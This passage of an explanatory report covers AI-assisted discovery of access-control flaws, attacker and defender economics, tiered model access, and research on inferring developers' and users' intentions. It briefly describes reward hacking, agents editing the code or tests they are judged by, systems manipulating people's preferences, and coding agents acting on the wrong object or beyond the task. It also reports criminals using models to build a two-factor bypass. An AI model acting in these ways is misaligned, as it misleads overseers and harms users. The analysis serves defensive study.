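Criminals can use the same kinds of models as developers to look for code that breaks its own rules. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 11, 2026) describes the clearest public case. A group of criminals planned to use an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, against many systems at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second login step that many services require after a password, in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web browser. The criminals still needed a valid username and password. Google worked with the tool's developer to disclose the flaw, and thinks that finding the exploit early may have prevented the attack.

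The tool's code required a second login step, but the developer had added an exception based on a mistaken assumption about what to trust. Such code looks correct to a conventional scanner, but Google argues that leading models can notice the conflict by "effectively reading the developer's intent". The evidence of the intended rule was unusually strong for this authentication flaw because the program both enforced the rule and contradicted it, much like the Linux driver that treated one address as both empty and valid. Seeing the conflict required no knowledge of how a particular company does business. The exception could still have been deliberate, because many services intentionally skip the second step for a device that the user has already confirmed.

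Google adds that leading models still struggle with the complex authorization rules of large organizations. That fits Semgrep's first test, in which Claude Code did badly on applications that spread their checks across several files.

Google has "high confidence" that a model helped the criminals both find the flaw and write the exploit, though it doesn't believe they used its own model, Gemini. The evidence it published is the style of the exploit script, which had many explanatory comments, a tidy textbook layout and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person who had already found it could have asked a model to write the code. Google may have other, unpublished evidence. The published evidence shows that criminals want flaws of this kind, but it doesn't show that a model found this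 one by inferring what the developer intended.

The same report describes groups linked to the Chinese and North Korean governments that use models for vulnerability research. One of them, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Other attackers experimented with giving a model more than 85,000 past cases from a Chinese bug-reporting platform. Google thinks these cases could help the model identify logic flaws it would otherwise miss.

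### What each side can find out

A company that checks its own invoicing application can give a model the private code, help pages and design documents. The company can also ask the developer whether colleagues were supposed to share invoices, and write down the answer. In Anthropic's test, supplying such a rule nearly doubled the number of bugs that code review found. An outsider usually sees only the pages and responses that the application sends, and has to guess the rest.

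With open-source software, attackers and defenders can read the same code, comments, tests and past fixes. Maintainers can also ask each other what they meant, but if they publish the answer, attackers can read it too. Publishing it probably helps maintainers more, because they can use a written rule to check every code path and reject mistaken reports, while attackers benefit only where the code still breaks the rule. *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from the open-source foundation CNCF, gives the example of software that requires full administrative rights to use. Letting its user do something privileged isn't a vulnerability, and a project whose threat model (its account of whom it defends against) makes this clear can quickly dismiss reports of this kind.

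Public fixes also help attackers. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn public clues about a vulnerability into a working exploit. This weakens embargoes, in which developers keep the details secret until a fix is ready. Access-control fixes may be especially revealing, because a new check shows both the rule and where the code broke it. For example, anyone who read Apache InLong's incomplete 2023 fix could have looked for the operation that its maintainers had missed.

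Attackers also have an easier question to answer than defenders. Suppose Chloe, who works for another company, wants to steal Ana's invoices. She only needs to know whether the request works and whether the invoices are worth having, not whether anyone meant to share them. The defenders do need to know whether the access was intended, because closing intended access would break a feature. If nobody ever decided who should see the invoices, the defenders have to decide before they can act, and Chloe can take the data in the meantime.

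False alarms are a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. An attacker with a private copy of an open-source application can test each suspected flaw and discard the ones that fail. Defenders can run the same tests, but confirming that a user can gain access doesn't establish whether the developer intended to allow it. Attackers lose some of this advantage when they have no copy to test, because the operator of a live service can record each attempt, and a long series of failures may expose the attacker.

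### Does low recall protect anyone?

In Semgrep's August benchmark, models with only a prompt found 7% to 38% of the known IDORs. One might hope that attackers will therefore miss most flaws as well. But an attacker may need only one. Suppose an application has 10 flaws, and a model finds each with a probability of 0.25, independently of the others. The probability that an attacker using this model finds at least one is

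1 − (1 − 0.25)^10 ≈ 0.94

The probability that a defender using it finds all ten is 0.25^10, or about one in a million.

This comparison makes the defender's position look worse than it is, because the defender doesn't have to find every flaw, only the ones that an attacker would find. If the defender searches first and repairs everything the search turns up, the attacker has to find something the defender missed. Let a be the attacker's probability of finding a given flaw, d the defender's, and k the number of flaws. If the two searches are independent,

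P(attacker finds an unrepaired flaw) = 1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^k

With 10 flaws and a = 0.25, the result depends heavily on the defender's search:

| Defender's search | Chance that the attacker finds an unrepaired flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| Independent, finds each flaw with probability 0.25 | 87% |
| Independent, finds each flaw with probability 0.73 | 50% |
| Finds exactly the flaws that the attacker's search would find | 0% |

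The 0.73 figure is GPT-5.6 Sol's recall inside Semgrep's scaffold. If the attacker uses an equally good scaffold and the searches are still independent, the attacker's chance of success rises again to 89%. Better tools for both sides therefore don't automatically favor the defender. The outcome depends heavily on whether the two sides find the same flaws.

The evidence is mixed on whether different models find the same flaws. The five models that Semgrep ran on its hardest repository found largely the same ones, so a defender who ran any of them and fixed what it found would have removed most of what an attacker could find with another. The three models in Echo's broader comparison mostly found different flaws. Defenders can catch more of what an attacker would find by scanning with several models and repeating the scans. They also need to scan again when a stronger model appears, since an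 attacker may use it on code in which an older model found no flaws.

The calculation also treats every flaw as equally useful, which exaggerates the danger. GitHub's researchers set aside more than half of the findings they inspected as too minor to matter. An attacker who finds one flaw may get only a list of project names. Low recall gives an application with few flaws some protection from a single search, but it does little to stop criminals like the ones in Google's report, who can search many applications and attack whichever turn out to be vulnerable.

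### How much skill and money does a search take?

In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026), a reporter with no coding experience from the news site CyberScoop describes using two free models to find a vulnerability in six hours. The flaw was in a plugin that more than 40,000 WordPress sites use. A third party confirmed it within 24 hours of receiving the report.

Otto had found a cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in administrator's browser submit a change the administrator never asked for. WordPress's standard defense is a token that helps show a request came from the intended page. The rule behind this defense is nearly the same for every website, so finding the flaw didn't require working out anything unusual about what this developer wanted. The story is good evidence that a beginner can now find a familiar kind of flaw,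 but it provides little evidence about flaws such as the invoice route. It is also a single success, and the reporter improved the odds by choosing a type of plugin where serious flaws seemed likely.

The cost of a search is unlikely to stop anyone either, since even ABSENTIA's thorough audits typically cost less than $50.

Bug bounties, which companies pay to outside researchers for valid reports, give some idea of what people find in practice. The largest set of figures comes from HackerOne, which runs such programs. Its *3 Signals You Can't Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report* shows valid IDOR reports up 29% in a year and 116% over five years, and reports of improper access control up 18% in a year. Reports of cross-site scripting, long common in bug bounties, have started to fall. The *9th Edition Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* puts the growth in all valid reports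 at 7% for the year to June 2025, so reports of access control flaws were growing much faster than valid reports overall.

That growth came before the strongest current models, so they can't have caused it. It may partly reflect researchers moving to flaws that scanners miss. The categories are also loose. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (Kaur, 2026) examined 200 public HackerOne reports labeled as IDOR or improper access control, and only 107 met its three inclusion criteria.

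HackerOne (2026) reports that in the following year, to June 2026, valid reports of all kinds rose by about 9%, to 92,194, and payments to researchers rose from $81 million to $89.1 million. Its public summary doesn't give separate figures for access control, so it is unclear whether the earlier trend continued. *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026) reports that when HackerOne asked researchers about their own work, 72% named business-logic flaws as their fastest-growing category, and 68% said AI had pushed them toward more complex bugs with higher rewards.

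HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, told Zorz that AI is good at finding large numbers of familiar bugs but less reliable when a flaw depends on how a business operates, such as a refund process that somebody can abuse. HackerOne earns its money from the work of human researchers, so Sprague has a reason to stress what they still do better. Google has no such reason but describes a similar limit, and the AnonVul agents also did worst on flaws involving workflows. Sprague declined to predict how long human researchers will keep this advantage.

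There is little sign so far that criminals are exploiting the flaws that AI finds. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) cites an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who looked at 300 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic or Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for securing software with its models. Attackers had exploited two of them, an SQL injection and a flaw that let people forge login sessions. But the count covers only flaws that defenders found and made public, so it can't include any that an attacker found first and kept secret.

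### Who has time to review and fix the flaws?

Defenders benefit from the discovery of a flaw only after someone confirms it and fixes the code. At the companies in HackerOne's data, the average time to resolve a report fell from 135 days to 62 in two years, yet the number of valid reports still open rose by 131%. The average includes only resolved reports, so teams may be fixing the easy ones faster while the hard ones wait.

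Reviewing the findings often costs far more than the search. The slides for Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) quote the security vendor Contrast Security on a scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Thirty minutes may be too low an estimate, since Christopher Robinson, the technology chief of the Open Source Security Foundation, says in Open Source For You's *AI-Generated Threats Push Open Source Security To Breaking Point* (2026) that developers need two to eight hours to assess a security report properly.

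The curl project, whose data-transfer program runs on billions of devices, closed its bug bounty on February 1, 2026, because of worthless AI-written submissions. Lead developer Daniel Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that, from March, good reports largely replaced the worthless ones and arrived at about twice the 2025 rate. By May, Stenberg was counting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (quoted in Willison, 2026). The maintainers then took all of July off from handling vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026) calls the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while, but says it is too early to know whether attackers gained anything from it.

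In November, an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers had agreed to the scans. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives their verdicts:

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but only five identified what the maintainers consider a vulnerability. The one report that was completely wrong had the issue backwards, and its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg concludes that the reports are of high quality but call bugs vulnerabilities much too readily.

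The disagreement is again about a rule that only the project can set, although these aren't authorization flaws. The maintainers had recently made it harder for a bug to qualify for the lowest severity level, so some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. A scanner that knew the new standard could have labeled them correctly. The maintainers would still have had to fix them, and 11 of the reported bugs were still waiting for a fix when Stenberg wrote the post.

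Other projects have limited who can send them reports. Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, received more than 30 reports in the month to January 15, 2026, more than its security team could handle. Researchers without a good record on HackerOne can no longer submit reports there and have to contact the team another way (Node.js, *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). In a Linux Foundation survey, large projects were the hardest hit, and their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern (Zorz, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, 2026).

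Michael Aiello, an OpenAI security executive, says that some maintainers have stopped accepting AI-generated reports even though most of the reports probably describe real bugs. In *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice* (Otto, 2026), he urges people who report flaws to check them carefully, keep the report readable and do more of the coordination themselves. OpenAI's program has developed 661 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 458 (69%). *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a similar effort by GitHub and Microsoft, a pilot that reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports, sent privately to six projects.

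Patches from outsiders will probably save maintainers less work for authorization flaws than for most other flaws, because the maintainer has to check the outsider's guess about the access policy as well as the code. Stating the assumed rule first, as in ABSENTIA's reports, would make that guess easier to check.

Delay matters because attackers move quickly once a flaw is public. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Sometimes it starts earlier, as in October, when attackers began exploiting flaws in PHP, a widely used language for websites, four days before the patches came out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*).

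Many companies leave serious flaws open for months. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 86% to 97% of open critical and high-severity flaws were at least 90 days old in data from the security vendor Detectify on 1,293 firms. Flaws that firms fix quickly soon drop out of this count, so it doesn't measure how long most fixes take. Still, attackers have a large stock of old flaws to choose from, and may have little need to look for new ones.

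A company that runs its own invoicing application is better placed than these figures suggest, because it can fix the invoice route on its own server and protect every customer at once. When the application is open source and each customer runs a copy, the fix protects only those who install it, and everyone else is exposed to attackers who can read the fix.

### Limits on who may use the models

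A developer who asks a model whether Ben can read Ana's invoice may send the same words as a thief. The company that provides the model can't always tell them apart from the request, so some providers also consider who is asking. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded a program that gives vetted security professionals access to its models with fewer safeguards. The Hacker News describes three levels:

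- Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins and analyzing and confirming vulnerabilities.
- Red Team Access adds authorized attacks on an organization's systems to test their defenses.
- Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards and is for a small number of verified organizations with permission to test safety systems.

Anthropic tested the access levels by running Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from a security benchmark. The safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt for users outside the program, and blocked 46 tasks for users with Defense Access. They blocked none for users with Red Team Access, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards.

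One objection to such limits is that they also hinder defenders. The 46 blocked tasks are weak evidence for this, because Anthropic may have meant to block them at the defensive level and permit them at the Red Team level. The AnonVul benchmark offers a better example. Because GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models, refused tasks, the researchers could not measure how well it infers business rules.

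The conflict is sharpest when someone tries to confirm a flaw. To prove that the invoice route is broken, a defender has to send the same forbidden request a thief would send and see whether the invoice comes back. Maintainers want this proof so that they don't have to investigate mere suspicions. Grant Bourzikas, the chief security officer of the internet company Cloudflare, complains in a CyberScoop article that AI scanners produce so many speculative findings that it has become harder to sort reports and prove that bugs are exploitable. Safeguards that let a model report a possible flaw but not test it could add to these speculative findings.

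Vetting reduces the problem for security companies and large organizations, which can show who they are and what they have permission to test. It may do less for a volunteer who maintains a small application, or for a newcomer like the CyberScoop reporter, who would have to apply before getting the same help. Anthropic argues that its test results justify offering these abilities to more defenders. It has evidence that access is useful, since Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities of all kinds between April and July 2026.

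How much the limits slow attackers depends on how far the restricted models are ahead of those anyone can download. The lead may be small for authorization flaws, since on the routes it mapped, ABSENTIA found nearly as many with an open-weight model as with Claude Sonnet 5.

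## Is inferring a developer's rule the same problem as inferring a person's goal?

A developer's code reflects both what the developer wanted and the mistakes they made, so anyone inferring an unwritten rule from it has to separate the two. Inferring a person's goal from their behavior poses the same problem. If someone who talks about saving money buys lunch out every day, they may value the lunches more than the savings or be bad at sticking to a plan. AI researchers have studied this problem for decades because a machine that could infer what people want wouldn't need a complete list of instructions.

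### From behavior to goals

In reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a system a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the system learns behavior that earns a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from the behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that even perfect behavior fits many reward functions. A function that scores every action as zero always fits, because every behavior then earns the same total. To choose among the functions that fit, they prefer those under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

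Watching the same person in different circumstances also helps. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that observing a person in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity, provided the observer already knows how the person turns goals into actions. In software, similar routes play the role of these different environments.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) extends the idea to written goals. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava when she writes the reward function, so it includes no penalty for lava, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive into some. The paper treats the function as evidence of what Alice wants, to be interpreted in light of the environment she designed it for. That environment had no lava, so the function gives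 no evidence of whether she minds it.

Their rule assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behavior the designer would like in the environment they have in mind. Let r̃ be the written function, r* the intended one and M̃ that environment:

P(r̃ | r*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · V(r̃, r*, M̃))

V is the average reward, scored by r*, that a robot following r̃ would earn in M̃. The number β represents the designer's skill. At β = 0 the designer picks a function at random, and at a high β they nearly always pick one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intention:

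P(r* | r̃, M̃) ∝ P(r̃ | r*, M̃) · P(r*)

P(r*) is how plausible the intention was before anyone saw the written function. In simulations, a robot went around the lava when it used an approximation of this rule and avoided places where the reward was uncertain.

The same calculation applies to the invoice route. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 90% chance that invoices are private and a 10% chance that all users share them, then finds that the route has no ownership check. The developer could have written the route with the check or without it. Let V be the share of the developer's test requests that the code handles as the developer wanted.

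If the developer only tried the route as Ana opening her own invoices, both versions handle every request correctly under either rule. The missing check is then no evidence about the rule, and the probability stays at 90%. If the developer tried all 12 pairs of users and invoices, the unchecked version handles only four correctly under the private rule, so the missing check is evidence that the developer wanted sharing:

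| What the developer tried | Assumed skill β | Probability that invoices are private |
|---|---|---|
| Ana opening her own invoices | any | 90% |
| All 12 pairs | 3 | 55% |
| All 12 pairs | 6 | 14% |

The last two rows have the same code and tests and differ only in how skilled the tester assumes the developer is. That assumption changes the answer from "probably private" to "probably shared".

### Why the same code fits several intentions

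Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens when nobody knows how skilled or rational the person is. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, the process that turns goals into behavior, including all the person's biases and errors. The observed behavior π is the result of applying one to the other:

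p(R) = π

An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. For any reward function at all, some planner produces the observed behavior from it. The invoice route gives a simple picture of this, because each of these pairs leads to the same unchecked code:

| What the developer wanted | How that became code |
|---|---|
| Invoices are private | The developer forgot the check |
| All users share invoices | The developer made no mistake |
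| Nobody may read any invoice | The developer did the exact opposite of what they wanted |
| The developer didn't care | The developer would have written this code whatever the rule |

The last two rows seem absurd only to someone who already has views about how developers behave. More observation doesn't rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and the ambiguity remains. A machine that acted on a wrong guess could do great harm, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the person's behavior makes the loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

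Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a goal and a planner, by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair determines the behavior, so no pair can be much simpler than the behavior itself. The explanation that the person wanted exactly what they did takes only a few more lines than a description of the behavior, so it is always among the simplest. Reversing both the goal and the planner also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's real goals from their opposite.

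The explanation people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to describe human errors in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, affect how much people will pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

In software, the simplest explanation is that the developer wanted exactly what the code does. The relations allowed and permitted are then identical, so no program has any violations. A tool that always chose this explanation would never report a missing ownership check. Comparing similar routes doesn't fully solve the problem, because "all invoices are private, but the developer forgot one check" is about as simple as "all invoices are private except through this route".

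The argument's weak point is that the length of a program depends on the language, so someone could invent a language in which the right explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" language, which nobody has defined precisely. They also argue, but don't prove, that the reasonable explanation is complex. Their proof that simplicity can't separate a goal from its opposite doesn't depend on that claim, however, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone can't identify a person's goal.

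### The difficulty of modeling mistakes

In "The easy goal inference problem is still hard", the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. In the "easy" problem, the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem far from solved.

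Machine learning usually improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only reproduces what the person would do, mistakes included. Doing better than the person also requires a model of which behaviors are mistakes, and more accurate predictions don't provide one. Christiano therefore calls this model of errors "the main affair" and thinks writing one down would be no easier than describing human behavior completely.

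A language model that perfectly predicted the code developers write would leave the check out of the invoice route whenever the real developer would have forgotten it. To report the omission as a flaw, the model also needs some information about which omissions are mistakes.

Simple models of error go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the relation between human preferences and behavior is too complex for any simple model to capture fully. They work out exactly how far behavior may depart from the standard models before those models lead to false conclusions about the goal. False beliefs can also make a goal hard to infer. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that differences between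 an agent's beliefs about the world and the world itself strictly limit what its behavior reveals about its goals. For example, a developer who wrongly believes that another file already checks ownership will leave the check out of the route, producing the same code as a developer who wanted sharing.

Christiano makes an exception for narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave fairly rationally and a simple model of error is about right. He does not extend it to running a company or designing a city. Access control seems closer to driving, because developers make a small number of familiar mistakes, such as leaving out a check or checking the wrong object, and a tool can look for each of them.

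### What narrows the choice

People constantly judge what others want and where they have slipped up, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share "normative assumptions", their term for beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. They don't think a machine can learn these assumptions from behavior alone, but if it were given a fairly small set of them, it might be able to infer the rest from data.

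Their illustration uses code. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a strong hand. She might bet because she wants to win money. Or she might want to lose money to Bob to flatter him, and think from his confidence that his hand is even stronger. These opposite goals lead to the same bet. But if a program made her decisions, its code might show which goal she has. A program trying to win would estimate her chances from the cards, while one trying to lose would estimate them from Bob's behavior. This works only if names in the program, such as "card_estimate", mean what they seem to mean. Names can mislead, as with the empty function that Semgrep found, which was named for a check it didn't perform.

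Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way people interpret speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, since the speaker could easily have said "all". Similarly, if a developer calls one route "public profile" and another just "profile", a reader of the code can infer that the second is probably not meant to be public. Both inferences depend on the shared assumption that people choose their words for a reason.

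A machine can also learn from cases where somebody has recorded the right answer. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a system on examples of behavior paired with the goals behind it. On simulated robot tasks, the system inferred goals from even very poor demonstrations as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. Software has a large supply of similar examples, because a published fix pairs faulty code with a correction, often with a note about what the developer had meant. Language models have been trained on many such fixes, and on a great deal of text in which people explain what they want and complain about what went wrong.

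Models' success at finding authorization flaws supports the view that such knowledge narrows the choice of possible intentions. ABSENTIA and NEO both rely on a model to infer what needs protecting, and both found most of the known flaws in their tests. These results don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that many intentions fit the same code, because the proof concerns an observer with no assumptions about people. They show that a model trained on human text has picked up assumptions good enough to identify many rules that developers later confirmed.

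The support is limited, though. Most of the known flaws in these tests break conventional rules, such as the rule that strangers shouldn't read private records, so a model can often succeed by assuming that the developer wanted what most developers want. When models had to write the exact rule for a repair, a wrong or incomplete policy was the most common fault. The tests also use published flaws, which somebody has already recognized as mistakes, so they leave out many of the cases where intentions are hardest to establish.

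### What software has and people often lack

A developer's rule is easier to recover than a person's goals for several reasons. An application may have 20 invoice routes to compare, but a person usually chooses a career or decides whether to have children only a few times, in different circumstances each time. A later fix shows that a developer rejected the earlier behavior, while people often live with a bad decision or defend it. A maintainer can also answer a question about one route fairly precisely, whereas a person may not know what they want from life.

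People's answers also depend on how they are asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of survey questions changes how people assess their own values. In another study they cite, some participants changed their minds about what was rational in a well-known puzzle about risky choices after researchers argued for one answer. In a dissertation on aligning AI with diverse values, Sorensen criticizes most earlier work for treating human preferences as uniform, when they vary between societies, between people and within one person. So there may be no single correct reward function.

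The two problems differ in degree. A developer may never have decided who can read an invoice, and Google changed its mind within two weeks about whether its API keys behaved as intended. But someone who wants a letter delivered to the right address has a goal as clear as any access policy. Inferring a person's goal is most like inferring a developer's rule when the goal is specific, conventional and easy to check, and least like it for the broad goals that most concern researchers such as Christiano.

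A system that acts on its view of a person can also change that person, whereas a program stays the same while a tool reads it. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they really like the products. In their mathematical model, a system that is uncertain about someone's goals can sometimes expect a higher reward if it changes the person's behavior to fit a goal that is easy to satisfy. Coding agents carry a milder version of this risk when they edit the code or tests they later use to infer the developer's rule.

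### When the evidence fits two explanations

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests how models infer what a person wants from deliberately ambiguous choices. A model sees up to 40 choices by one user. For example, the user might always prefer an AI assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. These choices fit a preference for avoiding harm and a preference for formal language equally well. The model then predicts whether the user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice.

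Across nine models, predictions followed the moral value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models generally did slightly worse. More examples made almost no difference, as expected when every example fits both explanations. Telling the models to look for the underlying value raised the figure to 33%, while having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%. The models predicted choices accurately when told which value a user held, so the difficulty lay in inferring the value.

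Neither answer is logically wrong, and some users do care more about style. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always reasonable, and they didn't give people the same test without naming the value. The result shows which assumption these models made, which is not the one most people would want from an assistant that makes moral choices for them. But the newest of the nine models was GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and current models may behave differently.

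### When a request leaves something out

Users often leave out requirements that their project already implies. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction omitted something that turned out to be necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, an agent could have inferred 52% from the project.

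Their benchmark, TiGanEval, has 64 tasks in software and research, each with five requirements. In one task, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The records show that the first payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The user doesn't know this. As in inverse reward design, the agent has to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user wants and look for more evidence elsewhere.

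The researchers compared three conditions. Agents received either every requirement or the user's partial instruction, and in a third condition they had orders to follow the partial instruction literally. These are the results for five of the models on their first attempt:

| Model | All five met, full instruction | All five met, partial | Share of requirements met, full | Share met, partial | Share met, literal |
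|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 94.1% | 69.4% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3% | 25.0% | 94.4% | 66.3% | 50.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 92.2% | 68.8% | 34.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1% | 10.9% | 93.1% | 58.4% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 88.8% | 48.8% | 31.9% |

The eight strongest models' rates of complete success fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when they had to infer what was missing. This overstates how poorly they infer, because one missed requirement fails the whole task. A model that meets each of five requirements independently with probability 0.94 meets all five about 73% of the time (0.94^5), but at 0.69 it does so only about 16% of the time. The share of requirements met fell by 23 to 43 points, still a large drop. But all eight models met more requirements when they tried to infer the user's needs than when they followed the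 instruction literally.

As with Anthropic's experiment on supplied rules, the full instruction also shows an agent where to look, so not all of the drop comes from failing to infer a requirement. In an audit of 100 failures, including some by weaker models, the evidence was usually available and the agents used it badly. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In 21, the agent ran a test that displayed the violation but never fixed it. In 10, it followed the user's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it. Only five failures were mainly due to the agent never running the test that would have settled the question.

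Agents did better on software than on research, where a missing requirement, such as a control condition, often causes no visible failure. This resembles the difference between a crash and a wrong permission. Feedback mostly helped with the problem the user had complained about. After the first attempt, the strongest models met at most 17.6% of the remaining unstated requirements before the user reported a problem with those requirements.

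### Asking the person

An agent that can't infer a requirement can ask. *An Interactive Agent for Requirement-Driven Candidate Sourcing* (2026) tested a recruiting agent by hiding half of the conditions in 40 job searches. The agent recovered 13.8% of the hidden conditions from the shortened request alone and 67.5% after asking a few targeted questions. The simulated recruiter answered truthfully from a complete list, which real people seldom have. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), where agents question a simulated client before building software, the client had fully revealed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements by the end, depending on the model.

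Agents often fail to ask about what the user left out. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users. Of the agents' 609 questions, 24% concerned a requirement the user hadn't stated, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and the rest were irrelevant. Users left out the most on tasks that involved finding information, but only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked anything in more than 5% of those cases.

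Even a good question can get an unhelpful answer. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and every attempt failed. A developer who has forgotten how an application works could mislead a tester in the same way.

Guessing what a person meant is most dangerous when the evidence leaves it unclear. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave agents 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of a project or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, from fully explicit to vague, and kept everything else the same. Some versions mentioned only "the old one" when several objects fitted that description.

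Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent affected the wrong object or did more than the task required in 56% to 68% of the runs in which it acted. When agents chose the wrong object, the main cause was a vague description of it. Warnings that an error would affect a shared or live system barely reduced the agents' willingness to act. The researchers had turned off the step in which a person confirms each command, so these rates may not apply where someone checks. The rates also don't measure how well the agents infer intentions, because even a highly skilled agent can't identify "the old one" if three objects are equally old and nothing else distinguishes them. The agent then has to ask, just as a tester would have to ask the company whether it shares its invoices.

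## Does a model that knows what was intended act on it?

A model may know what someone wants and still do something else. It might recognize that invoices are private when reviewing code, yet leave out the ownership check when it writes the route itself. Tests of generated code provide evidence about such lapses. A model might also know that a test is wrong and write code to pass it anyway. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the person who set the task did not intend.

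### Checks that nobody asked for

People who ask a model to build an application usually describe its features and say little about security. *BaxBench*, an early benchmark from 2025, tested models on writing 392 back ends (the part of a web application that runs on the server and answers requests). The best model's solutions were wrong or insecure 62% of the time. On average, about half of the working solutions had a vulnerability. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested coding agents on tasks from real projects, and over 70% of the working solutions had a vulnerability.

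Newer models write working code more often, but its security has improved less. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, from a company that sells security tools, scores each combination of scaffold and model on both:

| Scaffold and model | Working solutions | Secure solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 21.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.9% | 23.5% |
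| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% |
| Cursor, Claude Fable 5 | – | 29.1% |

At most a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions were secure. Running GPT-5.5 in Cursor instead of Codex raised the share of working solutions by 22 percentage points but the share of secure ones by less than two. So whatever helped the model finish the task did little to help it meet requirements that the functional tests didn't cover.

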